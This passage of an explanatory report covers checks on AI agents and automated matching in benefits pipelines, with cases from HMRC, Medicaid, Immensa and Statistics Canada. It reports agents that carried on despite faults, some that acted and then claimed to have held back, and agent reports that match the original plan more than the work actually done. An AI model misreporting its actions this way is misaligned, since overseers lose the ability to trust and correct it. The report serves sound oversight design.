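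The full method also compares two readings of each document. In one, the model looks for each field in turn and tends to produce a value even when the field is absent. In the other, it lists whatever the document contains and tends to miss inconspicuous fields. A value deserves less trust when the two readings disagree or when only the field-by-field reading finds it. In the group that the full method rated highest, 99.1% of fields were right.

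The test covered only 267 fields, and GPT-4o is an old model. The combined scores were also poor estimates of probability until Kumar recalibrated them, which cut the calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034. An agency that processes scanned payslips would have to recalibrate the scores on its own documents.

Newer studies disagree about how well a model's stated confidence predicts its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between the two, although models became more overconfident as tasks got harder. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy in five of six frontier models, and in some cases higher confidence went with lower accuracy. That study asked models to guess an author's age, a much vaguer task than reading a wage. The difference in tasks may explain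 much of the disagreement, but it also means an agency cannot take calibration on one task as evidence of calibration on another.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of scoring an agent's confidence, and all three gave scores higher than the agent's success rate. The scores helped to rank answers but could not be read as probabilities without recalibration. Access to more information may not help, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search made agents systematically overconfident.

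One cause of this overconfidence may be internal to the models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. As in self-review, a model's confidence also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models assigned almost no confidence to some wrong answers when a user supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own.

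It therefore makes sense to get the rating from a separate request that presents the value as someone else's work. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) includes such a prompt, which describes the data as coming from an untrustworthy assistant and asks for a rating of each field, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect". The prompt also asks whether a value is missing when it shouldn't be.

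Miscalibration costs money when an agency uses confidence to decide which records a person should see. A simple rule is to send a record to a person when:

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a review costs £5 and an error costs £100, the agency should review any record where the agent's confidence is below 95%. But if the agent states 97% and is right only 80% of the time at that level, the expected cost of errors is £20 per record, and the agency skips a £5 review that was worth doing. To correct this, staff can check a few hundred records by hand at each confidence level and use the accuracy they find in place of the agent's figure.

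### Whether agents abstain when they should

Abstention can fail even when an agent has all the information it needs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is sound and the other has a single fault that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two sources that disagree. A model passes only if it completes the sound version and abstains on the faulty one, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

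The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59% of the faulty ones.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average score of 28% and a best of 40%. In one example, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official register lists 2025. A benefits agent faces much the same problem when it is asked for June's wages but the dates in the file are from March.

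When models should have abstained, they behaved in four ways:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Equivalent at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped and explained | 59.9% | No comparison, with a note that June's file is missing |
| Stopped without explaining | 17.8% | No comparison and no reason |
| Carried on | 19.7% | March's wages delivered as June's |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% | Payments suspended, with a report that none were |

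Many of these failures happened even though the agent had seen the problem. In 74% of the failed runs where the fault came to light only during the work, the agent had already received the evidence and carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found something similar in reasoning models, whose internal states registered that a problem had no solution while their answers did not mention it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) had already found that reasoning models often answer questions that have no answer.

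Developers have since replaced all the leading models that Liu and colleagues tested. Newer models may do better, but progress among those tested was uneven. Recent Claude models gained 13 points and recent Gemini models gained 22 by abstaining more reliably, whereas GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. That is a good reason for a payment system to put the power to suspend outside the agent.

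### When a doubtful record justifies suspension

Suppose a match suggests that a family receiving Child Benefit has left the country. The agency can suspend the payment today and ask questions afterwards, or ask today and suspend in four weeks if the family has not shown that it is eligible. Both options stop payments to families who have left. The only difference is that the second keeps paying the family during those four weeks.

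The rate for one child is £27.05 a week in 2026-27, according to the National Audit Office, so four weeks' payment is £108.20. Let p be the probability that the family is ineligible, and H the harm, in pounds, of wrongly suspending an eligible family. Suspending first saves £108.20 with probability p and does harm H with probability 1 − p. It is justified only if:

p × £108.20 > (1 − p) × H

which gives:

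H < p ÷ (1 − p) × £108.20

| Probability that the family is ineligible | Where the figure comes from | Suspending first is justified if the harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | HMRC's first rollout | £66 |
| 50% | Illustration | £108 |
| 54% | HMRC's pilot, all matches investigated | £127 |
| 61% | HMRC's pilot, only families it suspended | £169 |
| 95% | Illustration | £2,056 |

Of the pilot's two rates, 54% is the fairer comparison with the rollout, but 61% is the better guide to the pilot's actual suspensions.

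At the rollout's rate, the limit of £66 is less than the £108.20 the family goes without. The family may get that money back later, so the harm may differ from £108.20. A household with savings might lose only an hour on the phone, but for one that misses the rent or goes overdrawn, the harm could easily be several times the payment.

The calculation leaves out several things:

- It counts a pound saved by the government as equal to a pound's worth of harm to a family. Many people would give more weight to the family.
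- It assumes that the agency never recovers what it pays an ineligible family during the four weeks. If it recovers half, every limit in the table halves.
- It covers one child. With two, four weeks' payment is £179.80, and the limit at 38% rises to £110, but the family also goes without more money.
- It treats everyone in a group alike. A claimant with a one-way ticket and no UK job is more likely to have left than one with both a job and a child at a local school.
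- HMRC treated people who did not reply as ineligible, so p may be too high.

There is a reasonable case for fast suspension. HMRC said it had suspended payments immediately in similar small exercises, and that the law gave it discretion where someone's eligibility was in question. Few people attended the telephone interviews it offered at the start of the pilot, and a stopped payment gets people's attention. Money may also be hard to recover from someone who has moved abroad. If a match is right 95% of the time, most plausible estimates of harm fall below the limit.

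But waiting four more weeks would have cost about £1 million, assuming the one-child rate for the roughly 9,300 ineligible families in the latest count by Marks. That is less than 2% of the estimated total saving of £60 million, and waiting would have let about 14,400 eligible families keep their payments while they replied.

### What should come between a match and a cut

Checking a second source is often the easiest safeguard. When HMRC finally checked employment records in the first rollout, it cleared 5,327 families. If those families were all eligible, the share of ineligible families among the rest was about 51%, up from 39% for the whole group. That raises the limit on acceptable harm from about £70 to £111. This one check improved the match considerably, but not enough to clearly justify immediate suspension.

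The second source has to be independent. Two databases that copy the same wage file will always agree, whether the file is right or wrong. An empty result can also be weaker evidence than a match. A current UK job is good evidence that someone lives in Britain, but the lack of one is weak evidence that they don't.

The notice should identify the record that caused the doubt, such as a flight on a particular date with no return. HMRC's letters asked for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from the family's doctor. A family that never boarded the plane has no return ticket to send, but it could resolve the matter quickly if it knew which flight was in question.

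People then need time to reply while payments continue. A month is a sensible minimum if they must get documents from an employer or a school. If someone doesn't reply, the agency should record "no reply", which is a kind of missing data, and try to reach them another way before it treats silence as an answer.

### When officials defer to automated output

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff had made each suspension by hand. About 14,400 eligible families still lost payments. Without the early employment check, staff had little evidence to weigh against the travel match.

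Officials also tend to leave automated results alone. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The program relied on a short questionnaire, which was unlikely to be right that often, so staff probably left some wrong results in place.

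The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. People may therefore defer to official-looking advice in general, in which case replacing a program's recommendation with a colleague's would not solve the problem.

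Staff can catch bad data when they have something to compare it with. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history.

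The order in which people see information also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting a computer's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. Managers should therefore expect complaints about a review process even when it works.

At the benefits agency, a reviewer should see the original wage record, the declaration and the flag, and write down a view before seeing what the rule recommends. The reviewer also needs the authority to clear the claim without a supervisor's signature. Reviewing the 860 flagged claims at ten minutes each would take about 143 hours, or a week's work for four people. If the agency has only one half-time reviewer, the review will become a formality.

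*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that agencies should show that oversight works before they rely on it. Mixing seeded errors into the reviewers' queue is a practical way to test this.

### The law in December 2026

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 provides the clearest protection against acting on a match alone. Under the Act, an agency generally cannot suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must also send the person a notice of its findings and wait out the reply period, which is 30 days unless the programme sets its own. Exceptions include one for certain benefit payment data in which the agency has a high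 degree of confidence.

Verifying income includes confirming the period in which the person actually had the money. A debt based only on averaged annual earnings, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, would not meet that standard. But the Act covers matches that involve federal records, so it may not apply when a state compares its own wage data with its own benefit files.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget also set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The rules apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect, such as one about access to a government service. The agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who use it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements, and the memorandum does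 not bind the states that run Medicaid.

Under the EU AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act's requirements for these systems cover, among other things, data quality, record-keeping and oversight by people with the competence and authority to intervene. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these systems. Parts of a pipeline may fall outside the requirements, because the Act does not cover simple programs that only follow rules written by people, and an agent that only tidies files may qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

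In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. When an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. These safeguards do not generally require notice before a payment stops. An official who approves hundreds of suspensions a day without other evidence may not provide meaningful involvement, in which case the safeguards would still apply.

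### Medicaid work rules as a live test

New Medicaid work rules are putting many of these safeguards into practice. They apply to the nearly 20 million adults covered through the programme's expansion, though many are exempt. Most of the others must work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or earn at least US$580 a month, according to *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid.

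States have to check their own data first. CMS's full rule, *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), lists payroll records, food-assistance records and the past 12 months of medical claims among the sources. If these confirm that someone meets the requirement, the state generally cannot ask for more proof.

When the data cannot confirm that a person is eligible, the rule treats their eligibility as uncertain. The state sends a notice, and the person has 30 days from receiving it to reply. Coverage continues in the meantime. Before ending coverage, the state must consider every other way the person could qualify, give at least ten days' warning and offer a hearing. Tennessee's system had failed to meet some of these requirements.

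The rule especially limits what states can infer from missing medical data. "Medically frail" people are exempt, and claims records can help show that someone qualifies. But a state cannot conclude from a lack of claims that a person is well enough to work, because claims arrive late and people without coverage may not have seen a doctor. This restriction works like a flag that marks data as missing and blocks the decision.

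One weakness is that the letter is called a "notice of noncompliance", although CMS explains that it works like a request for information and that the state has not yet made a finding. A database that stores only "noncompliant" would lose that distinction. States should record "unable to verify" and keep "found noncompliant" for cases they have decided.

The safeguards also make claimants supply documents when data is missing. Until the end of 2027, states may accept a person's word when their records lack the information, but at least six require documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). From 2028, all states must generally ask for documents if people can reasonably get them. Someone too ill to work who can't afford a doctor may struggle to prove they are ill.

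The rules were due to take effect by January 2027. But in November 2026, the government offered states a grace period until 30 June to test their systems without ending coverage for noncompliance, as Landi reported in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (2026). States have until 11 December to decide whether to use it. About a dozen have said they will, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December without it, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

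The same law tightened the work rules for food assistance, where there is already a warning sign. ABC News reports that the number of people receiving food assistance in Arizona fell by about half between June 2025 and August 2026, and that state officials blamed their own difficulties in carrying out the changes.

States that take the extra time can measure how often their data are wrong before anyone loses coverage. Suppose a state cannot verify that 10,000 people meet the rules, and sends them notices. If 6,000 prove that they comply or are exempt and 4,000 don't reply, the state might conclude that 40% are noncompliant. It should phone a random sample of those who didn't reply. If half of the sample meet the rules, the true rate is closer to 20%, and cutting off everyone who didn't reply would remove about 2,000 people who were entitled to coverage.

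## Monitoring the pipeline while it runs

The checks described so far test for anticipated faults. Unforeseen faults also occur while a pipeline runs, and someone has to notice them by reading its logs, checking its results and listening to the people it affects. In several documented cases, people outside the technical team noticed first, and the organisation took weeks to act on their reports.

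### Twenty-two silent failures in eight weeks

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in an agent system that Wu runs as a personal assistant on a single computer. About 40 scheduled jobs collect articles and notes, and language models turn them into digests that the user receives by chat. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

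The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output found about 70% of them, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents.

In one case, a stray character in text from the web made a request to a language model fail. The program wrote error messages to the same channel as its data, so the next step received "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of notes. The model at that step had instructions to find themes across the notes. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system delivered this as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send error messages to a separate channel.

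For months, 67 of the checks were recorded as passing without checking anything. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field, but the code for these 67 was in a field with another name, so the program ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this after breaking something on purpose to test a new check, which didn't detect the fault.

In the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked a backup job. It had also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and their empty results were recorded as normal. A monitoring program should therefore record checks that could not run separately from checks that ran and found nothing.

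Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, but those added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from happening again.

These figures come from one system with one attentive user, and Wu's 70% is approximate. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also helped build the system and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The unit tests appear to perform poorly partly because the figures count only silent incidents, which exclude any fault a test caught. The figures also omit failures that nobody has noticed yet.

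The user of Wu's personal assistant reads its digests, but nobody at a benefits agency reads 200,000 wage comparisons, and each claimant sees only one result. The closest equivalent is for someone to read perhaps 20 finished cases a week from the declaration to the letter, as the claimant would. Wu set aside only 30 minutes a week to read the output and still found more this way than the automatic checks did.

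Automating that reading has had limited success. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that scans each day's output for signs of known faults and sends anything suspicious to a language model. The scanning rules caught all six examples of known faults and raised no false alarms on four sound texts, but they missed all four examples of new faults. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left nothing in the output that such a program could read. The program itself also had ten silent failures. It can take over the search for known faults, which leaves people more time to look for new ones.

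### What to watch, and who watches it

| What to watch | Example of what it can reveal | Who watches |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage and action logs | The June comparison used March's wage file | A data engineer, after every run |
| Totals at each step | The share of claims with a matching wage falls from 90% to 70% | A data engineer, after every run |
| Outcomes by region and group | Suspensions triple in one local office | A benefits official, every week |
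| Complaints, calls and appeals | Several callers with the same employer dispute their wage | The call-centre manager, every day |
| Records checked by hand | A small share of wages belong to the wrong person | A team that does not run the pipeline, every month |

Lineage is the record of which sources and steps produced a given value. An action log lists every file the agent opened and every command it ran. The software that runs the agent should write both to storage that the agent cannot change.

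An agent's own report is a poor substitute for its action log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with action logs in thousands of real coding sessions. Reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model could recover roughly a fifth of the log from the report alone. Reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done.

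Agents often have good reason to leave details out of their reports, since readers rarely want a list of every file an agent read. The study also cannot show how often the reports were false. A language model found support in the log for 66 of 99 sampled claims, but a person reading the same logs accepted only 36, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that measure. Still, the results justify having a program compare an agent's log with its report. At the benefits agency, the program should list any source file that appears in the log but not in the agent's summary, and any step that deleted or overwrote rows.

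Monitoring totals should cover what each step did as well as how many rows it produced. In August 2014, Statistics Canada reported that the country had gained only 200 jobs in July, then corrected the figure to 42,000 (NEWS1130, *Report makes five recommendations in wake of July labour force survey error*, 2014). The agency surveys 56,000 households a month, and a program fills in missing replies, partly from the same person's answers the month before. In *Review of the July 2014 Labour Force Survey release*, Julien and Kuntz found that staff had changed the layout of a file without realising that this program used it. The program could no longer find people's June job status, so it counted too many people who had been working in June as unemployed or out of the labour force.

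The logs contained no error codes. Analysts and senior managers questioned the figure at several meetings but accepted it. This was somewhat reasonable, since the survey had shown a gain of 200 jobs or fewer nearly a fifth of the time when employment was growing. A programmer found the fault after publication, while investigating why an earlier month's results would not reproduce. The agency then added the measure that would have exposed the fault, the share of July's records that the program had matched to June's.

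### One laboratory among many

A fault in one region or supplier can go unnoticed in a national total. In September 2021, Immensa's private laboratory in Wolverhampton began processing the public's coronavirus tests under its second government contract. Its staff had set the threshold for a positive result incorrectly. The results arrived in the usual format, but many infected people were told they had tested negative. UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* gives an initial estimate of 43,000 wrong results out of about 417,000 between 2 September and 12 October.

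The evidence was in a daily email that NHS Test and Trace, which held the contract, sent to a wide group of staff. It listed each laboratory's positivity rate, the share of its tests that were positive. Immensa's rate was below 1% on most days, apart from a few spikes, one of which reached 18.9%. Staff were watching how many samples were unusable and how long results took, but they did not actively monitor positivity because it varied with where the samples came from.

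That is a real difficulty, but there is a way around it. Suppose a laboratory receives 8,000 samples from people with symptoms, who test positive at a rate of 10% nationally, and 2,000 from routine screening, where the rate is 1%:

expected positives = 8,000 × 0.10 + 2,000 × 0.01 = 820

If the laboratory reports 80, the mix of samples cannot explain the shortfall. Regional differences in infection could explain part of it, so the comparison should use regional rates where they exist. A benefits agency can calculate expected suspensions for each local office and payroll provider in the same way, and should check unusually low numbers as carefully as unusually high ones.

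A later study, *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, put the number of false negatives at around 39,000. It estimated that they led to about 24,000 additional reportable cases in the worst-affected areas (range 6,000 to 34,000). Like the larger estimate of harm from England's lost test results, this estimate relies on comparing areas, so it shares some of the same uncertainty. The agency now monitors positivity across the country and reviews regional laboratory reports every day, according to UKHSA (2022).

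### Complaints, calls and appeals as measurements

People affected by the Immensa fault noticed it within a week. Many had tested positive on a rapid test at home and then received a negative result from the laboratory.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 September | The laboratory began work under its second contract |
| 8 September | A local health team in Bristol logged the first report of conflicting results |
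| From 13 September | Reports came in from councils, test sites and the public helpline |
| 22 September | The central operations team registered an incident; a local team suggested that the laboratory might be the cause |
| 30 September | Local staff raised the same suspicion again |
| 7 October | Analysts showed that the conflicting results were concentrated in the South West and some other regions |
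| 12 October | Officials traced the results to the laboratory and suspended its testing |

The central team assumed throughout September that the home tests were at fault. UKHSA found no evidence that anyone had followed up the two local warnings about the laboratory. The team had received many complaints, but nobody had sorted them by laboratory. Concerns about using identifiable patient data also delayed matching people's home results with their laboratory results.

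Call handlers should record each complaint with the claim number and the figure in dispute. A program can then group complaints by employer, payroll provider, local office and agent version. Five disputes in a week may be normal for the whole agency, but five about the same payroll provider are a reason to inspect its file.

The number of calls also needs a baseline. If 4% of people normally ring to dispute a suspension letter, the agency can set a rough limit like this:

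limit = expected calls + 3 × √(expected calls)

For 500 letters, the expected number of dispute calls is 20 and the alarm limit is about 33. For 50 letters, the expected number is two and the limit is about six. Seven disputes from 50 letters (14%) would therefore raise an alarm, as would 34 from 500 (6.8%). A fixed percentage threshold would be too sensitive in weeks with few letters or too slow to raise an alarm in weeks with many.

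A low number of complaints can also mean that callers can't get through, which a system that counts only completed calls would miss. When US states resumed checking people's Medicaid eligibility in 2023, CMS (2023) reviewed each state's average waiting time and the share of callers who gave up, alongside the share of people who lost coverage for procedural reasons such as a missing form. In Nevada, more than half of callers gave up, according to PBS's *Federal officials raise concerns about long call center wait times*.

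Appeals arrive later, but they end in a ruling on who was right. The useful measure is the share of appeals that claimants win, broken down by reason. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt were an early signal of this kind.

### How many records to check by hand

Complaints rarely reveal errors in a claimant's favour, and some people who lose money never complain. A random sample can reveal both kinds of error if someone compares each sampled record with its original sources.

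If a share p of the records is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, the agency needs that figure to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of records that are wrong | Wrong records among 200,000 | Records to check | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 29 | 5 hours |
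| 1% | 2,000 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 200 | 2,995 | 499 hours |

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker misses one in five, finding an error rate of 1% takes 373 records instead of 299.

A sample with no errors does not mean that there are none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for this situation, which works for samples of more than 30:

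upper limit of the 95% confidence interval = 3 ÷ n

If the agency checks 300 records and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 2,000 wrong records among its 200,000 claims. If it finds three errors, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Random samples often miss a fault confined to a small group. Suppose one payroll provider handles 400 of 200,000 claimants, and all 400 wages are wrong. That is 0.2% of the claims, so a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of them (0.998³⁰⁰). If only 40 of the 400 are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 94%.

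To sample by group, the agency could divide its claims into ten groups, with the small provider as one of them, and check 30 records from each. The total is still 300, but the chance of finding at least one of the 40 wrong wages rises from 6% to about 96%. To estimate the error rate for the whole agency, staff must weight each group by its size. If all 400 of the small provider's wages are wrong and everything else is right, a tenth of the sampled records will be wrong but only 0.2% of all claims. This method works only if the agency chooses the right groups, so it should vary them, for example by region one month and by type of claim the next.

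US unemployment insurance has used audits of this kind for decades. Investigators rebuild a sample of claims from verified information, then record the cause of any error and who was responsible, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. They check refusals as well as payments. States draw separate weekly samples of refusals for three kinds of reason, such as earnings or how the job ended, according to another Department of Labor document. *Workers Denied* (2025), a report from the US workers' rights organisation NELP, notes that one purpose of the audits is to find system-wide problems so that states can prevent future errors.

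Each state audits 480 paid claims a year, or 360 in the ten smallest, according to the US Department of Labor. That is enough to estimate an annual error rate but too few to detect a fault early. If a fault affects 5% of payments for two weeks, a state that audits about nine claims a week has a 40% chance of sampling none of the affected payments.

### Test records and seeded errors

The agency already tests the agent on invented claimants before release, and it can also run them through the live pipeline. Their records should enter at the start, in the claims database and the wage file, and pass through every step alongside the real ones. After each run, a program compares the invented claimants' results with the correct ones. If an invented claimant with a blank wage is marked for suspension, the pipeline stops.

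US hospitals similarly test the systems doctors use to order medicines. Testers enter simulated patients and dangerous orders to see whether the hospital's own system raises a warning. The orders come from real cases in which patients suffered serious harm or died, according to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* used the same test to compare one supplier's product at its default settings with the product as hospitals had set it up. A benefits agency should likewise distinguish a product's default settings from its own, because a supplier's demonstration does not test the agency's settings.

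The pipeline's last step must block any payment to test records, and published statistics must leave them out. They should otherwise look like real records, so that the agent and staff do not treat them differently. Every region and payroll group should have at least one, since ten test claimants in London won't expose a fault that affects only Leeds. Test data can leak into real records. In Wu's system, automatic tests added invented failures to the live monitoring history about three times a day for roughly two months.

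Staff can test the alarms by seeding errors. For example, they could run the live checks on a copy of the wage file without its last 9,000 rows, then measure how long the alarm takes to reach the person on duty and how long that person takes to respond. They should also switch off each check in turn, on a separate copy, and confirm that the fault it guards against now gets through. If the result is the same with the check on and off, the check does nothing, like Wu's 67 empty checks.

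### Every change is a new release

Statistics Canada treated its file change as routine maintenance. The analysts who reviewed the July figures knew a change was coming but learned only during their review that it had taken effect. Nobody mentioned it when senior managers questioned the results. Julien and Kuntz recommended formal oversight for every change to the survey's systems, however small it seemed.

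Changes to AI agents can be just as easy to underestimate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write shorter answers. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests. Users' complaints led Anthropic to the problems, although at first the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

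The underlying model service was unaffected, so an agency that had locked its model version could still have received a worse agent. Anthropic now tests each model broadly whenever it changes these instructions, and it introduces riskier changes gradually.

Changing the model can alter results even when everything else stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave the same prompts to several versions of Claude. One wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. A database function from one model passed every test and then failed one the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change at the provider. Models can also vary from run to run, so one failure is weak evidence of such a change, but either cause is a reason to repeat tests after release. *PRISM* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, reruns all its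 tests daily to detect unannounced changes within 24 hours.

| Change | What went wrong in practice | What to test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | HMRC's temporary staff could not do the employment check | A set of past cases, decided by the new team |
| Model version | A new version returned a different format | All invented claimants, several times each |
| Prompt | Anthropic's limit on length lowered quality | The same, with the old and new prompts |
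| Software around the model | Anthropic's agent forgot its earlier reasoning | Long tasks with interruptions |
| Data window | HMRC's travel data grew from one year to five | Dates, and results for each year of data |
| File layout | Statistics Canada's program lost people's June answers | Every program in the pipeline, including those nobody meant to change |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatic retesting after a change to the model, the prompt or the document collection the model uses. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and would suspend an agent whenever the provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. For payments, it is better to keep using the old version until the new one passes. If the provider withdraws the old version first, suspension is the right response, so the agency needs a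 way to work without the agent for a few weeks.

### Running two versions, then raising the cap

Before a new version makes any decisions, it can run beside the old one on the same live data. Staff act only on the old version's results. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the difference:

D = share of cases on which the two versions decide differently

Suppose each version would suspend 4,000 of the 200,000 claims. The totals match, but 800 claims appear only on the old list and 800 only on the new one. The versions therefore disagree on 1,600 claims, so D is 1,600 ÷ 200,000, or 0.8%. Staff know which claims to examine, though a difference may be an improvement. D doesn't count changes that leave the decision the same, such as a wrong wage in the letter to someone both versions would suspend, so the agency should compare the figures too.

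The agency should decide in advance what result would justify the switch, because the people who built the new version will want it to pass. Wu set such rules before activating the program that reads the assistant's output. On its first trial run, the program falsely flagged repeated star ratings in roughly ten sources. Wu fixed the fault before the alarms could affect anything. The program then ran live for 12 days without an alarm, and Wu reported its accuracy as unknown rather than perfect.

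After the parallel run, the new version should start with a small number of real cases, to limit the harm from anything the tests missed. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks at 50 enquiries a week. If a new version is wrong about 30% of the people it suspends, capping it at 100 suspensions would result in 30 wrong ones, while making all 4,000 at once would result in 1,200.

The cap should rise only when staff know how the earlier cases ended, including those of people who did not reply. If all 100 suspensions in the first stage prove correct, the estimated upper limit on the error rate, by the rule of three, is about 3%. Another 1,000 without an error would lower that limit to about 0.3%. Each stage should include cases from every region, because a fault such as HMRC's missing records of journeys through Ireland may affect only one region.

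### Alarms that people answer

The operations team that handled the Immensa complaints typically logged 8,000 issues and incidents a month. UKHSA attributes the delay mainly to the assumption that the laboratories could not be wrong and to poor links between teams. The volume probably contributed too, because people who receive many alarms that need no action start to dismiss them (alarm fatigue).

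It helps to lower each check's false-alarm rate and to sort alarms by the response they require. A failed row count should stop the run and trigger a phone call to someone. An unusual number of calls about one employer needs a same-day response, while a small shift in average wages can wait for the weekly report. Each alarm needs a named person to respond and a deadline. If an alarm has gone off 20 times without anyone needing to act, staff should change its limit or remove it.

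An alarm also has to reach someone when the system it monitors has failed. Wu's assistant once stopped delivering messages for nine hours. A night-time filter held back the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A second program recorded a warning but sent it to nobody, and a third reported a successful restart without checking that the system worked. Alarms should travel by a route separate from the system they monitor. Sending staff a short message every morning when all is well also helps, because they can notice if it doesn't arrive.

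### Who can stop the pipeline

Someone on duty must be able to stop the pipeline at any hour without asking permission. At the benefits agency, payments should continue during a stop and new suspensions should wait. An unnecessary stop would then delay wage comparisons by a few days, which is much less harmful than hesitating and possibly leaving thousands of people without their income. The call-centre manager should have the same power to stop the pipeline as the engineer, since the first evidence of a problem may come by phone. Restarting should require both an engineer and a benefits official to agree that they have found the cause.

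Some stops should be automatic. If a run would suspend more people than the cap allows, the program should hold the whole list, because the first 100 names on a faulty list are no more likely to be correct than the rest. The agent should not be able to raise the cap or restart the run.

The person in charge should pause the pipeline before confirming the error. The programmer at Statistics Canada raised the alarm on a Friday morning, but the agency didn't decide to withdraw the figures until the following Tuesday, after it had confirmed the size of the error. That delay may be acceptable for a statistic, but a benefits pipeline could send out thousands of suspension letters in four days.

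Sometimes the order to stop has to come from outside. In August 2023, CMS told states to check their Medicaid systems for a fault in how they handled renewals. States that found it had to pause procedural terminations for the people affected, restore their coverage and fix the system. The White House Office of Management and Budget's rules for high-impact AI require US federal agencies to watch for changes in the system, its data and its context, and to safely stop using any system that does not meet the minimum requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt from those requirements, although agencies must still apply them where practicable. A pilot that can stop people's payments therefore needs its own cap and a designated person with the power to end it.

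## Repairing the data and the decisions

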